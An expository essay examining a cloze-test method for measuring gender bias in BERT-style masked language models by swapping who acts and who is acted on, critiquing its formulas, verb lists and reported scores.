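# Measuring gender bias in BERT-style models by swapping who acts and who is acted on

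## Masked language models, agents and themes

A masked language model is a computer program that predicts missing words. Given a sentence with a gap, it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, which it learns to do from a very large amount of ordinary text. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is the best-known example. Because people wrote the training text, the probabilities partly reflect how people write about women and men. Researchers have used such models for years to look for gender bias, mostly by examining which occupations a model pairs with which gender.

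Dutta, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Societal Inequality from Model Biases*, used verbs to measure gender bias. They gave models sentences such as "A [MASK] guides a woman" and "A [MASK] guides a man", then compared the probability of "man" in the first with the probability of "woman" in the second. They reasoned that these probabilities would be equal if a model treated the genders alike. They found large gaps when the blank stood for the person acting and small ones when it stood for the person acted on. The interpretation of those gaps depends a good deal on where the probabilities come from.

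### How a model fills a blank

In the training procedure described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), software picks 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage at random and replaces most of them with the symbol [MASK]. The model has to recover the original tokens from the words on both sides. The paper gives the example "my dog is hairy". If the software picks "hairy", the model usually receives "my dog is [MASK]". One time in ten it receives a random word instead, as in "my dog is apple", and one time in ten the sentence is unchanged. The exceptions are there because [MASK] doesn't appear in the tasks the model is later used for, and training only on masked sentences would prepare it poorly for them.

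The penalty for each guess is larger when the model gave the true word a lower probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce this penalty over billions of words. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the true words.

Hugging Face's *BERT large model (cased)*, a documentation page on a model-sharing site, shows the model's output for the sentence "Hello I'm a [MASK] model." The most probable completion is "male", at 0.227, followed by "fashion" (0.091), "new" (0.058), "super" (0.045) and "famous" (0.033). These five words account for about 45 percent of the total probability, and the rest is spread over the other tokens in a vocabulary of roughly 30,000. "Fashion" ranks second because the word "model" follows the blank. A program that saw only "Hello I'm a" would probably give it a lower probability.

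Behind each probability is a raw score. The model computes one for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ exp(s_v)

Here s_w is the score of the word w, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The result is the completion probability of w. Because the completion probabilities for a blank add up to 1, a word's probability can fall for reasons that have little to do with that word. For example, "woman" may become less probable in some sentence because "nurse" or "teacher" fits the blank better there.

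Wilson Taylor described fill-in-the-blank exercises in 1953, under the name "cloze procedure", as a way to measure how readable a text is, and language teachers still use them. Devlin and colleagues credit Taylor's exercise as the inspiration for their training method. In work on language models, a cloze test is a sentence with [MASK] in place of one word. Dutta and colleagues give the example "In the [MASK], it snows a lot", where "winter" is a likely answer. A model returns a number for every word, rather than one answer as a pupil would, so an investigator can compare "man" with "woman" even when neither is the top choice.

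### BERT, RoBERTa and Megatron

Dutta and colleagues tested three models. The original BERT came in two main sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and was trained on a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion). RoBERTa is largely the same design with better training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They trained for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and varied which words they hid each time they reused a passage. They also dropped BERT's second training task, predicting whether two passages belonged together.

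The name "Megatron" covers two kinds of model. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about how to spread the training of one very large model across hundreds of processors. To show that their method worked, the team trained a BERT-like masked model with 3.9 billion parameters and another with 8.3 billion that writes text from left to right, like OpenAI's GPT-2. NVIDIA, the chipmaker where they worked, also distributes a masked Megatron with 345 million parameters. Dutta and colleagues list "Megatron" without a size. They presumably used a masked model, because the test requires filling in blanks, but it could have had either 345 million or 3.9 billion parameters.

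The three models also have overlapping training text. RoBERTa's includes all of BERT's, and the masked Megatron was trained on nearly the same sources as RoBERTa: Wikipedia, the same book collection, news articles, web pages and stories. If all three show the same gender gap, that is weaker evidence of a general pattern than if they had been trained on separate text.

These models work differently from chatbots. The models behind ChatGPT and its competitors produce text one token at a time and predict each token only from those before it. In "A [MASK] guides a woman", a model of that kind would have to predict the second word from "A" alone, without seeing the verb or "woman", so the test in this form suits only masked models. Dutta and colleagues call their three models "large language models", which can mislead because that phrase has mainly meant the left-to-right kind since ChatGPT became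 popular at the end of 2022, as the research guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out.

BERT-style models are still heavily used, usually in parts of software that people don't see. Engineers call them encoders because they turn text into numerical representations that other software can sort, match or score. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists some current uses: finding documents for a chatbot to draw on, filtering the text on which developers train larger models, and scoring answers during reinforcement learning. The new encoder it presents still learns by filling in masked words. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of the original BERT's smaller version in March 2025 alone. Later that year, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) put text encoders at more than 45 percent of downloads among the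 site's leading publishers, against 9.5 percent for left-to-right text models. Download counts leave out chatbots that companies run on their own servers, so they don't show which kind of model people use more overall.

Encoders have stayed in use largely because of their low cost, but on some tasks they are also better for their size. One is natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. On a standard NLI benchmark, Weller and colleagues found that an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a left-to-right model with a billion, even after the larger model had extra training in filling blanks. NLI is also the task that led Dutta's group to their gender test.

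### Agents and themes

The test depends on the distinction between the agent, who performs an action, and the theme, who is acted on. Many linguists call the theme the "patient". In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with a fight between two animals. In "the tiger punched the panther", the tiger is the agent and the panther is the theme. In "the tiger was punched by the panther", the tiger is still the grammatical subject, but it is now the theme and the panther is the agent.

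The subject and the agent are therefore different in every passive sentence of this sort, and a reader has to use the verb's form and the order of the nouns to work out who hit whom. The test sentences avoid this complication because they are all active. Dutta and colleagues define the roles by position, so in "X verbs Y", X is the agent and Y is the theme. This works well for "guide" or "slap", but "agent" is a poor fit for the subject of a verb like "fear", since the person who fears someone isn't doing much to them.

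### Why verbs need a test of their own

Gender bias about occupations is easy to test because an occupation concerns one person. The investigator changes that person's gender and compares the model's predictions. In an example on the Hugging Face page, BERT's top completions for "The man worked as a [MASK]" are "doctor" (0.065), "cop" (0.057), "mechanic" (0.044), "waiter" (0.038) and "teacher" (0.035). When "man" is changed to "woman", they become "nurse" (0.257), "waitress" (0.167), "teacher" (0.046), "secretary" (0.036) and "maid" (0.033). Some of the difference is close to grammar, since "waitress" is the female form of "waiter", but "nurse" and "mechanic" are harder to explain that way. The predictions for the woman are also far more concentrated, with the top two jobs receiving 42 percent of the probability, compared with 12 percent for the man.

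"The husband tortured the wife" and "the wife tortured the husband" contain the same words. A method that only records which words occur together will treat them as the same sentence, because "husband" and "wife" each occur once near "tortured" in both.

Many measures of bias ignore who acts and who is acted on. They rely on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. These measures use distance to detect bias. If "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", the embedding has picked up an association. This works fairly well for nouns and adjectives. But Dutta and colleagues point out that "husband" and "wife" are likely to be about equally far from a verb like "torture", no matter how much more often one tortures the other in the text. Their own measurement came out near zero when they ignored the roles.

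A cloze test avoids the problem because the investigator decides where the blank goes. The model predicts the torturer in "A [MASK] tortures a woman" and the victim in "A woman tortures a [MASK]". BERT's input includes the position of each word, so the two sentences can produce different probabilities, though the model may not use word order as a human reader would.

### The divorce-court project

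This work began with a study by Dutta and colleagues, who wanted to measure gender inequality in Indian divorces. Surveys on the subject tend to be small, perhaps because divorce still carries a stigma in India, but court proceedings are public. The group downloaded 86,911 documents from 2012 to 2021 that contained the word "divorce" from Indian Kanoon, a free legal search engine. Not all of them were divorce cases, since the word can also be used figuratively, and a filter for words such as "husband", "wife" and "decree of divorce" cut the number to 25,635. In 17,306 of these, the group could establish which party was the husband and which the wife, and they rewrote every mention of the litigants to identify them as such. The two-gender scheme fitted the material because India did not recognise same-sex marriage, though the group acknowledges that it oversimplifies gender.

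That left some 30 million tokens of legal prose, far too much to read. The group planned to use an NLI system to check whether each sentence that mentions, say, torture supports "A man tortures a woman" or "A woman tortures a man". Counting the results would show how often the records describe each spouse as the torturer. But the ready-made system they started from was built on RoBERTa. If RoBERTa had learned to associate such acts with men harming women, the system might find male torturers more often than the records warranted, and some of the inequality in the results would come from the system itself. The group therefore needed to test it for this bias before trusting its results about Indian marriages.

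An NLI system in effect estimates P(H | P), the probability of a hypothesis H given a premise P, which here is a sentence from the court record. They argue for a word-prediction test because little was known about P(H), the probability that the underlying model assigns to the hypothesis without a premise, when the hypothesis contains just a man, a woman and a verb. Gender bias in P(H) could carry over into the system's verdicts. They were also concerned about research on topics other than divorce, which might be distorted if it relies on a model that assigns a lower probability to a woman inspiring or guiding someone than to a man doing so. The cloze test measures P(H) only indirectly. It gives the probability of one word given the rest of the sentence, which is related to the probability of the whole sentence but not equal to it.

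## The four test sentences and the two scores

The test takes one verb at a time and puts it into four sentences. For "guide" they are:

1. A [MASK] guides a woman.
2. A [MASK] guides a man.
3. A man guides a [MASK].
4. A woman guides a [MASK].

The blank stands for the agent in sentences 1 and 2 and for the theme in sentences 3 and 4. As Dutta and colleagues describe it, the test uses only the probability of the word that gives the sentence one man and one woman. That word is "man" in sentences 1 and 4 and "woman" in sentences 2 and 3.

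Two subtractions follow. The gap for the agent is the probability of "man" in sentence 1 minus the probability of "woman" in sentence 2. The gap for the theme is the probability of "man" in sentence 4 minus the probability of "woman" in sentence 3. The group repeats this for every verb on a list and averages the gaps for each role:

Agent score = (1/|V|) Σ [P(man | A [MASK] v a woman) − P(woman | A [MASK] v a man)]

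Theme score = (1/|V|) Σ [P(man | A woman v a [MASK]) − P(woman | A man v a [MASK])]

V is the set of verbs, |V| is its size, and the sum runs over every verb v in V. P(man | A [MASK] v a woman) is the completion probability of "man" in that sentence. Both scores can range from −1 to 1.

If a model treats men and women alike, Dutta and colleagues expect the two probabilities in each bracket to be equal for every verb, so that both gaps are zero. (Whether a model of ordinary English ought to satisfy these equalities is a separate question.)

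The signs of the two gaps are easy to misread. Sentence 1 with "man" in the blank and sentence 3 with "woman" in the blank both become "A man guides a woman". Sentences 2 and 4 can both be filled in to give "A woman guides a man". So a model that strongly associates guiding with men and being guided with women would tend to have a positive agent gap and a negative theme gap. A positive theme gap means that "man" is the more probable word for the person being guided, which is not the usual stereotype.

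The equalities apply to each verb, but the scores are averages over verbs. Gaps of 0.3 for one verb and −0.3 for another average to zero, even though the model violates the equality for both. A score near zero therefore doesn't rule out large gaps in both directions. In a test of occupations, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, avoid this problem by averaging the absolute values over jobs, but this loses the direction of the bias. A signed average is reasonable for measuring whether a model leans towards men overall, but it should come with a measure of how much the verbs differ, and Dutta and colleagues report none.

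Their average also gives every verb the same weight, even when the sentence is odd. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) object to equal weighting and give more weight to sentences that BERT predicts better. They hid each word of a sentence in turn and scored how badly BERT predicted the hidden words, with higher scores for worse predictions. "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" scored 13.8, although both come from the same template. The scores for "A man guides a woman" and a sentence with a rare legal verb could differ at least as much.

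### "Inspire" and "guide" on three scales

Dutta and colleagues report BERT's probabilities for two verbs. With "inspire", BERT assigns "man" a probability of 0.20 when a woman is the theme, and "woman" a probability of 0.16 when a man is the theme. With "guide", the probabilities are 0.71 and 0.36.

Both scores compare probabilities by subtraction. Other researchers often use ratios or log-odds. The odds of a word are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. A probability of 0.71 therefore gives odds of 0.71/0.29, or about 2.45, and a probability of 0.36 gives odds of about 0.56. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these numbers, 0.90 and −0.58, which differ by about 1.47.

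| Verb | P(man), woman as theme | P(woman), man as theme | Difference | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspire | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| guide | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.97 | 1.47 |

On all three scales, "man" is ahead of "woman" for both verbs and the gap is larger for "guide", but how much larger depends on the scale. By subtraction, the gap for "guide" is almost nine times the gap for "inspire". In log-odds, it is a little over five times as large. By ratio, "man" is 97 percent more probable than "woman" for "guide" and 25 percent more probable for "inspire", which makes the gap roughly four times as large. The gap for "inspire" looks negligible as four percentage points but fairly substantial as 25 percent. Because the published figures have only two decimals, the true difference for "inspire" could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.05.

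The scales diverge most when probabilities are small. Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.02 in one sentence and "woman" has a probability of 0.01 in its counterpart. The difference is 0.01, a quarter of the difference for "inspire", but the ratio is 2, slightly higher than for "guide". If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98 instead, the difference is still 0.01, but the ratio is barely above 1. The difference in log-odds is about 0.70 in both cases.

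Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, use the logarithm of the ratio because many of the words they study are very improbable, and plain subtraction would hide nearly all the variation among them. Hossain and colleagues also use a logarithm.

For the agent score, subtraction makes some verbs count much more than others, even though all verbs have equal weight. If "inspire" and "guide" were the only two verbs, the average difference would be 0.195, and "guide" would supply 90 percent of it. Verbs for which the model gives most of the probability to words like "teacher", "nurse" or "dog" can contribute very little, because neither "man" nor "woman" has much probability. I don't think this makes subtraction wrong, since the difference in probability may be what matters to someone worried about the model's most likely output. But an average difference of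 0.3 doesn't mean that men are 30 percent more probable than women as agents.

### The printed formula for the theme

The theme score has a further problem. When Dutta and colleagues explain what they expect of an unbiased model, they compare "man" in "A woman guides a [MASK]" with "woman" in "A man guides a [MASK]". The formula they print is different:

(1/|V|) Σ [P(man | A woman v a [MASK]) − P(woman | A woman v a [MASK])]

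Here both probabilities come from the sentence with a woman as agent. The formula is the same in the preprint and the conference proceedings.

The comparison described in the prose changes the agent's gender along with the answer, just as the agent score changes the theme's gender. It compares how probable a man is as the target of a woman's action with how probable a woman is as the target of a man's. The printed formula keeps the woman as agent and compares how probable a man and another woman are as her target. A model could give equal probabilities in one comparison and very unequal ones in the other.

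For example, suppose a model gives these made-up probabilities: 0.30 for "man" and 0.15 for "woman" in "A woman guides a [MASK]", and 0.40 for "woman" in "A man guides a [MASK]". The comparison in the prose gives 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, while the printed formula gives 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so the two scores have opposite signs.

The printed theme formula is probably a mistake, because it never uses the third test sentence, "A man v a [MASK]", and there would be little reason to list an unused sentence. The printed agent formula does match the prose. But Dutta and colleagues say a positive theme score means that a man is more likely than a woman to be the theme, which fits either version of the theme formula. The paper doesn't make clear which version produced its published theme scores.

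If the printed formula did produce the published figures, the contrast between large agent gaps and small theme gaps is harder to interpret, because the two scores would be based on different comparisons. Anyone who can recover the exact model versions and verb forms should be able to find out which calculation reproduces the figures by running both on the same models.

### What same-gender sentences would add

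The agent score leaves out "A man guides a man" and "A woman guides a woman". Including them would need no new test sentences, because when BERT fills the blank in "A [MASK] guides a woman", it computes probabilities for both "man" and "woman", and the test discards the one for "woman".

That number matters because very different patterns could produce the published gap for "guide". The table below completes the example in two ways. Only 0.71 and 0.36 are BERT's published probabilities. I invented the numbers marked with an asterisk.

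| Case | Sentence | "man" | "woman" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A [MASK] guides a woman | 0.71 | 0.20* | 0.09* |
| 1 | A [MASK] guides a man | 0.50* | 0.36 | 0.14* |
| 2 | A [MASK] guides a woman | 0.71 | 0.20* | 0.09* |
| 2 | A [MASK] guides a man | 0.10* | 0.36 | 0.54* |

The agent gap is 0.35 in both cases. In case 1, "man" is the more probable agent whether the theme is a woman or a man, so the result can reasonably be described as a bias toward male guides. In case 2, "man" is about 3.6 times as probable as "woman" when the theme is a woman, and "woman" is 3.6 times as probable as "man" when the theme is a man. The model therefore gives higher probability to a guide whose gender differs from the guided person's, with no overall bias toward male guides. The gap arises because other words take up more than half the probability in the second sentence.

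A little algebra separates the two explanations. Call the probabilities of "man" and "woman" a and b in the first sentence, and c and d in the second. The test compares a with d. On a logarithmic scale,

log(a/d) = ½[log(a/b) + log(c/d)] + ½[log(ab) − log(cd)]

The first term is the average preference for "man" over "woman" within each sentence. The second depends on how much probability the model gives the two words in the first sentence compared with the second, regardless of which word is more probable. For "guide" the left side is log(0.71/0.36), about 0.68. In case 1 the terms are 0.80 and −0.12, so the preference for "man" accounts for all of the 0.68 and slightly more. In case 2 they are −0.01 and 0.69, so the preference for "man" accounts for none of it.

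The two completions the test compares are still unequal in case 2, since the model gives a man guiding a woman nearly twice the probability of a woman guiding a man. But the "other words" might include "girl", "nurse" and "lady", so the model could also be giving substantial probability to female guides that the test doesn't count.

The same-gender probabilities also allow a comparison that the test leaves out. If swapping "man" and "woman" throughout a sentence should make no difference, then "man" in "A [MASK] guides a man" should be as probable as "woman" in "A [MASK] guides a woman". These probabilities are 0.50 and 0.20 in case 1, which favours men again, and 0.10 and 0.20 in case 2, which favours women.

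BERT seems to prefer different-gender pairs in at least some settings. Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards WinoQueer*, compared sentences such as "He is divorcing her" and "She is divorcing her". The smaller BERT gave the different-gender sentence the higher score in 73.8 percent of pairs, and the larger one in 76.3 percent. SpanBERT, a related model that learns to predict whole stretches of hidden text, was close to even, at 46.0 and 48.4 percent. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, found that newer language models were also less likely to predict a romance between two characters of the same gender. Both studies are about couples, so a preference that appears with "divorce" may be weaker or absent with "guide".

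The agent score compares two completions that each have one man and one woman, so a preference for mixed pairs would cancel out if it raised both probabilities by the same amount. The printed theme formula compares a mixed pair with a same-gender pair, so it would tend to produce clearly positive theme scores if BERT's preference for mixed pairs extends to these verbs. The published scores are mostly close to zero, which is weak evidence that the group used the version in the prose.

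### Other words for men and women

"Man" and "woman" are only two of the words that could fill the blank. In "A [MASK] guides a man", BERT gives 0.64 of the probability to words other than "woman". If "girl" had a probability of 0.15 there, and "boy" had only 0.03 in "A [MASK] guides a woman", adding the younger pair would change the comparison from 0.71 against 0.36 to 0.74 against 0.51, and the gap would shrink from 0.35 to 0.23. With other numbers, the gap could just as easily grow. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023), which compares "He" with "She" at the start of a quotation, cautions against inferring a gender preference from two words when the vocabulary has many other gendered words. It also warns that one of the two words may be more probable in general, a problem that applies to "man" and "woman" too.

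"He" and "she" can't be added to the existing test because "A he guides a woman" isn't English. They need a template without the article, such as "[MASK] guides her", and the choice of words can change which model looks worse. Hossain and colleagues scored models on the average size of the base-2 log ratio between a male and a female word, so a score of 1 means a twofold preference. On "he" and "she", the smaller BERT scored 1.27 and the smaller RoBERTa 1.64. On "his" and "her", BERT scored 2.51 and RoBERTa 1.58, which made BERT look like the more biased model. The sentences around the blank also changed ("[MASK] dreams of being..." became "[MASK] dream is to become..."), so the pronouns may not fully explain the reversal.

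One remedy is to use many pairs. Shrestha and colleagues use 94, including "father" and "mother". But a father guiding someone is a different situation from a man guiding someone, so a model's predictions might reasonably differ between the two. "Man" and "woman" are a sensible choice for a first test because they are common, match in age and register, and convey nothing else about the person.

### People who are neither men nor women

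The test does not cover anyone outside its two gender categories, which is normal in this field. Hafner and colleagues cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, over 93 percent of which treat gender as binary.

Adding a word such as "nonbinary" to the subtraction would not be enough to extend the test, because a blank can hold only one token and the word may be split into several. Hafner and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the pieces (in practice they add the logarithms). They gave 16 models, including two versions of RoBERTa, openings such as "The person who has testosterone is", and looked at the probability of various continuations. None of the models ever ranked "nonbinary", "transgender" or a similar term above both "a man" and "a woman". Several gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" lower probabilities than they typically gave random nouns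 like "windscreen" and "courthouse".

A swapped pair with one of these terms would probably show an enormous gap for almost any verb, mostly because the term is rare in the training text, so it would be hard to learn anything about the verb from the gap. But a score for men and women can't replace the missing comparison. Shrestha and colleagues tested models on words for personality and character, and found that ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, showed no bias between men and women but the most bias involving neopronouns, newer pronouns that some nonbinary people use. The larger version of RoBERTa had the most bias between men and women and little or none involving neopronouns.

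### The form of the verb

The published templates show the verb only as the letter v, and Dutta and colleagues don't state which form they inserted. The present tense, as in "guides", is most likely, because elsewhere in the paper they write "A man tortures a woman". But their verbs come from *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017), for which annotators judged which participant a verb gives more authority. Those annotators saw the verbs in the past tense, in frames such as "X rescued Y". The frames used letters in place of people so that gender wouldn't influence the answers.

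The difference in tense could affect the probabilities. "A man guides a woman" reads like a photo caption, while "A man guided a woman" could come from a novel or a news story, and women may appear as agents more often in one kind of text than in another. An uninflected verb would be a bigger problem, because in "A [MASK] guide a woman" the word "guide" looks like a noun and "tour" becomes a plausible answer. BERT's 0.71 for "man" makes it unlikely that the group used that form for "guide", but anyone repeating the test would still have to choose between present and past tense, and should probably try both.

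## The verbs tested and the size of the gaps

Dutta and colleagues ran their test on two lists of verbs. One has 1,222 power verbs, which give the agent more authority than the theme. It comes from the lexicon Sap and colleagues built in 2017 to study film scripts. The other has ten unpleasant verbs common in the divorce records. Each published score is an average over one of these lists, so its meaning depends on which verbs the list contains.

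### The power lexicon

A verb can imply which of two people has more authority. If X "dominates" Y, X has some control over Y. If X "honors" Y, the writer implies that Y is more important or authoritative. Sap and colleagues also compare "He implored the tribunal to show mercy" with a version in which he demands it. The request is the same, but he has less authority than the tribunal when he implores and more when he demands.

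Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged each of about 1,700 transitive verbs (verbs that take an object). They chose whether the subject or the object has more authority, or whether the two are similar. According to the instructions, the subject outranks the object in "X vetoes Y", the object outranks the subject in "X idolizes Y", and the two have similar status in "X loves Y". The example in the paper's main text is in the past tense ("X rescued Y"), but the form in the appendix has "X rescues Y". The workers therefore probably judged the verbs in the present tense, which is most likely the tense used in the cloze test.

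The labels X and Y don't specify gender, but workers may still have imagined one. Someone who reads "X overrules Y" may picture a judge, and picture the judge as a man. If that happened often, the workers' answers would partly reflect which verbs people associate with men, and a male lean on those verbs would be less surprising. Sap and colleagues report no check for this. The effect is probably small for "dominate", whose meaning makes the answer clear, and larger for verbs where the workers had to guess.

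### How well the workers agreed

Two workers judging the same verb chose the same label 56 percent of the time. If "similar" counts as agreeing with either of the other answers, the figure rises to 96 percent. So the workers often disagreed about whether a verb implies any difference in authority, but one chose the agent and the other the theme only about 4 percent of the time.

Sap and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34. Alpha is a standard measure of agreement that allows for luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

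α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement among the raters and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Raters who always agree score 1, and raters who do no better than chance score 0. At 0.34, the workers disagreed about two thirds as much as chance would predict. That is low by the usual standards, which *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives as 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones.

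Alpha is low partly because one answer dominates. The workers labeled the agent as having more authority in 72.8 percent of the verbs, and the rest split almost evenly between the theme and neither. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, notes that alpha can be low in this situation even when raters often agree.

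The workers' exact agreement of 56 percent is about what chance would produce, since two people who drew labels at random in the published proportions would match 57 percent of the time. But the random pair would give opposite answers about 20 percent of the time, five times as often as the workers did. These chance rates are rough, because the proportions describe the verbs' final labels, and the individual answers may have been more evenly distributed. The labels therefore separate "dominates" from "honors" fairly reliably, but they don't reliably separate either verb from "loves".

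Some of the 1,222 power verbs probably belong in the neutral group. *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (Neugarten, 2025) applies the lexicon and lists "defeat" and "educate" among the verbs that raise the agent's power score, and "need" and "dread" among those that lower it. These scores are plausible, but "know" also raises the agent's score, and "A man knows a woman" doesn't obviously imply that he has any authority over her.

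A verb's implications also depend on the rest of the sentence. In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) had people judge verbs inside phrases from news articles instead of between X and Y. When they then reduced each English verb to a single score, the power label changed in 29.2 percent of cases. Agreement was low in this study too (alpha averaged 0.22 for English), so some of those changes are probably noise. A verb's usual object also affects whether a test sentence makes sense. People veto bills and plans, so "A [MASK] vetoes a woman" is barely English. Sap and colleagues don't mention requiring that a verb make sense with a person as its object, so the equally weighted average may include many such sentences.

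The same weakness matters less when the lexicon is used to analyze existing texts, which is its more usual role. *Riveter* (2023) describes a program that looks up the verbs from a collection of texts in the lexicon, and *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) used that program to study how Wikipedia describes wars in different languages. Few combinations of verb and participants in such texts are nonsense because writers chose the verbs to fit the participants, whereas Dutta and colleagues put the same man and woman around every verb on the list.

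The 1,222 verbs tested are 72 percent of the lexicon's 1,700, so they evidently include all or nearly all the verbs that the workers had judged to favour the agent, not just especially commanding ones. An average over so much of the lexicon is fairly close to an average over common transitive verbs in general.

### Ten verbs from the divorce records

The unpleasant verbs are "abuse", "assault", "beat", "burn", "cheat", "misbehave", "rape", "slap", "threaten" and "torture". Dutta and colleagues chose these ten for the divorce study from the most frequent verbs in the records. As a check, they looked up each verb's valence, a rating from 1 to 9 of how pleasant people find a word. The ten verbs average 2.7. A set of unpleasant words from earlier psychological research, which includes a few of the ten, averages 2.16.

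They made no matching list of pleasant verbs. "Love" and "care" were too rare in the divorce records they used to train word embeddings, which need many examples of each word. That is a good reason to leave such verbs out of the embedding study, but it doesn't apply to the cloze test, because BERT and the other models were trained on far larger collections of ordinary text. With a pleasant list, the group could have checked whether the verbs' unpleasantness affects the gap.

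"Misbehave" doesn't fit the template because it takes no object. A man can misbehave towards a woman, but he can't "misbehave a woman". A model still returns probabilities for "A [MASK] misbehaves a woman", but they are weak evidence of whom it associates with mistreating whom. Because the list has only ten verbs, this one could raise or lower a score by as much as 0.1.

"Burn" and "beat" are grammatical in the template, but they can lead to answers that aren't people, such as a candle for "burn" or a drum for "beat".

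### The scores

Dutta and colleagues report these averages:

| Verbs and score | BERT | RoBERTa | Megatron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power verbs, agent score | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Power verbs, theme score | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Unpleasant verbs, agent score | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Unpleasant verbs, theme score | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The three agent scores for the power verbs are nearly the same. "Man" is on average 30 to 33 percentage points more probable as the agent when the theme is a woman than "woman" is when the theme is a man. BERT's gap of 0.35 for "guide" is close to its average for the list, while its gap of 0.04 for "inspire" is far below that average.

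Since the probability of "woman" can't be less than zero, the agent score also implies that BERT gives "man" an average probability of at least 0.32 when a woman is the theme. That is a large share for one word out of roughly 30,000, and it leaves at most 0.68 for all other words combined, including "doctor", "mother" and "friend".

The theme scores for power verbs are between 0.01 and 0.04. Differences this small could mean that the models treat men and women almost equally as the people acted on, or only that both probabilities are small. In "A man pulls a [MASK]", words such as "gun" and "cart" may take most of the probability and leave little for "man" and "woman". In "A [MASK] pulls a woman", most of the plausible answers are people. Some of the contrast between the agent and theme scores may therefore come from the kinds of words that fit each blank. Ratios would help to distinguish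 these explanations, but Dutta and colleagues report only differences. It also remains unclear which theme formula they used.

A model that had learned only that men tend to act on women would have a positive agent score and a negative theme score. In the table, only BERT on the unpleasant verbs has that combination. The other five theme scores are positive, so "man" is slightly ahead as the person acted on as well. A general lean towards the word "man", stronger at the start of the sentence than at the end, would fit those five results better.

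The models differ much more on the unpleasant verbs. RoBERTa's agent score rises to 0.49, so its average probability for "man" as the person who abuses, slaps or threatens a woman is at least 0.49. This result bears most directly on the divorce project, since the group's NLI system was built on RoBERTa. But RoBERTa also has the highest theme score, 0.12. By the comparison in the paper's prose, this means "man" is more probable as a woman's victim than "woman" is as a man's. Together, the two scores look more like a strong tendency to fill either blank with "man" than an association of violence with women, which the theme score alone would suggest. Megatron has the same pattern with smaller numbers.

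BERT's theme score of −0.04 goes the other way. By the same comparison, "woman" is slightly more probable as a man's victim than "man" is as a woman's, in line with the stereotype. If the printed formula produced the number, it means instead that BERT gives a female victim a slightly higher probability than a male one when the attacker is a woman. Either way, the score is an exception to the group's own summary that the models mildly favour men even as the theme. It is also too small to support much, since a gap of −0.4 for "misbehave" and none for the other nine verbs would give the same average.

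A high agent score isn't always flattering to men, since on the unpleasant verbs it associates them with rape and torture. The power list mixes admirable and harmful acts, because educating someone and trapping someone both give the agent more power. Dutta and colleagues were worried that a model might assign women a lower probability of guiding or inspiring others, and an average over both kinds of verb doesn't isolate that problem. Neugarten explains that the Riveter program also includes an older lexicon that covers sentiment. It could be used to sort the power verbs by tone, which would show whether the gap is as large for helping as for hurting.

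### What the averages hide

Dutta and colleagues published only the twelve averages and the probabilities for "inspire" and "guide" from their cloze results. They reported no significance tests or measure of spread across verbs. An agent score of 0.32 could come from a gap of 0.32 on every verb, or from gaps of 0.96 on a third of the verbs and none on the rest. The theme scores near zero could likewise average out large gaps in opposite directions.

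A significance test would add little for the agent scores on power verbs. Every gap lies between −1 and 1, so gaps that average 0.32 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.95. Dividing by the square root of 1,222 gives a standard error of at most 0.027. (The standard error is roughly how far the average would typically move with a new sample of similar verbs.) Even in this worst case, BERT's score is more than eleven standard errors from zero, too far to be explained by chance in which verbs were sampled.

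The averages for the ten unpleasant verbs are less certain. Suppose that the gaps for individual verbs have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible given that "inspire" and "guide" are 0.31 apart. The 95 percent margin of error would then be about 0.02 for the long list and 0.21 for the short one. All three theme scores for unpleasant verbs would be compatible with zero, and BERT's agent score of 0.23 would barely exceed the margin of error. On the power verbs, BERT's theme score would be compatible with zero, while RoBERTa's and Megatron's would be slightly above it.

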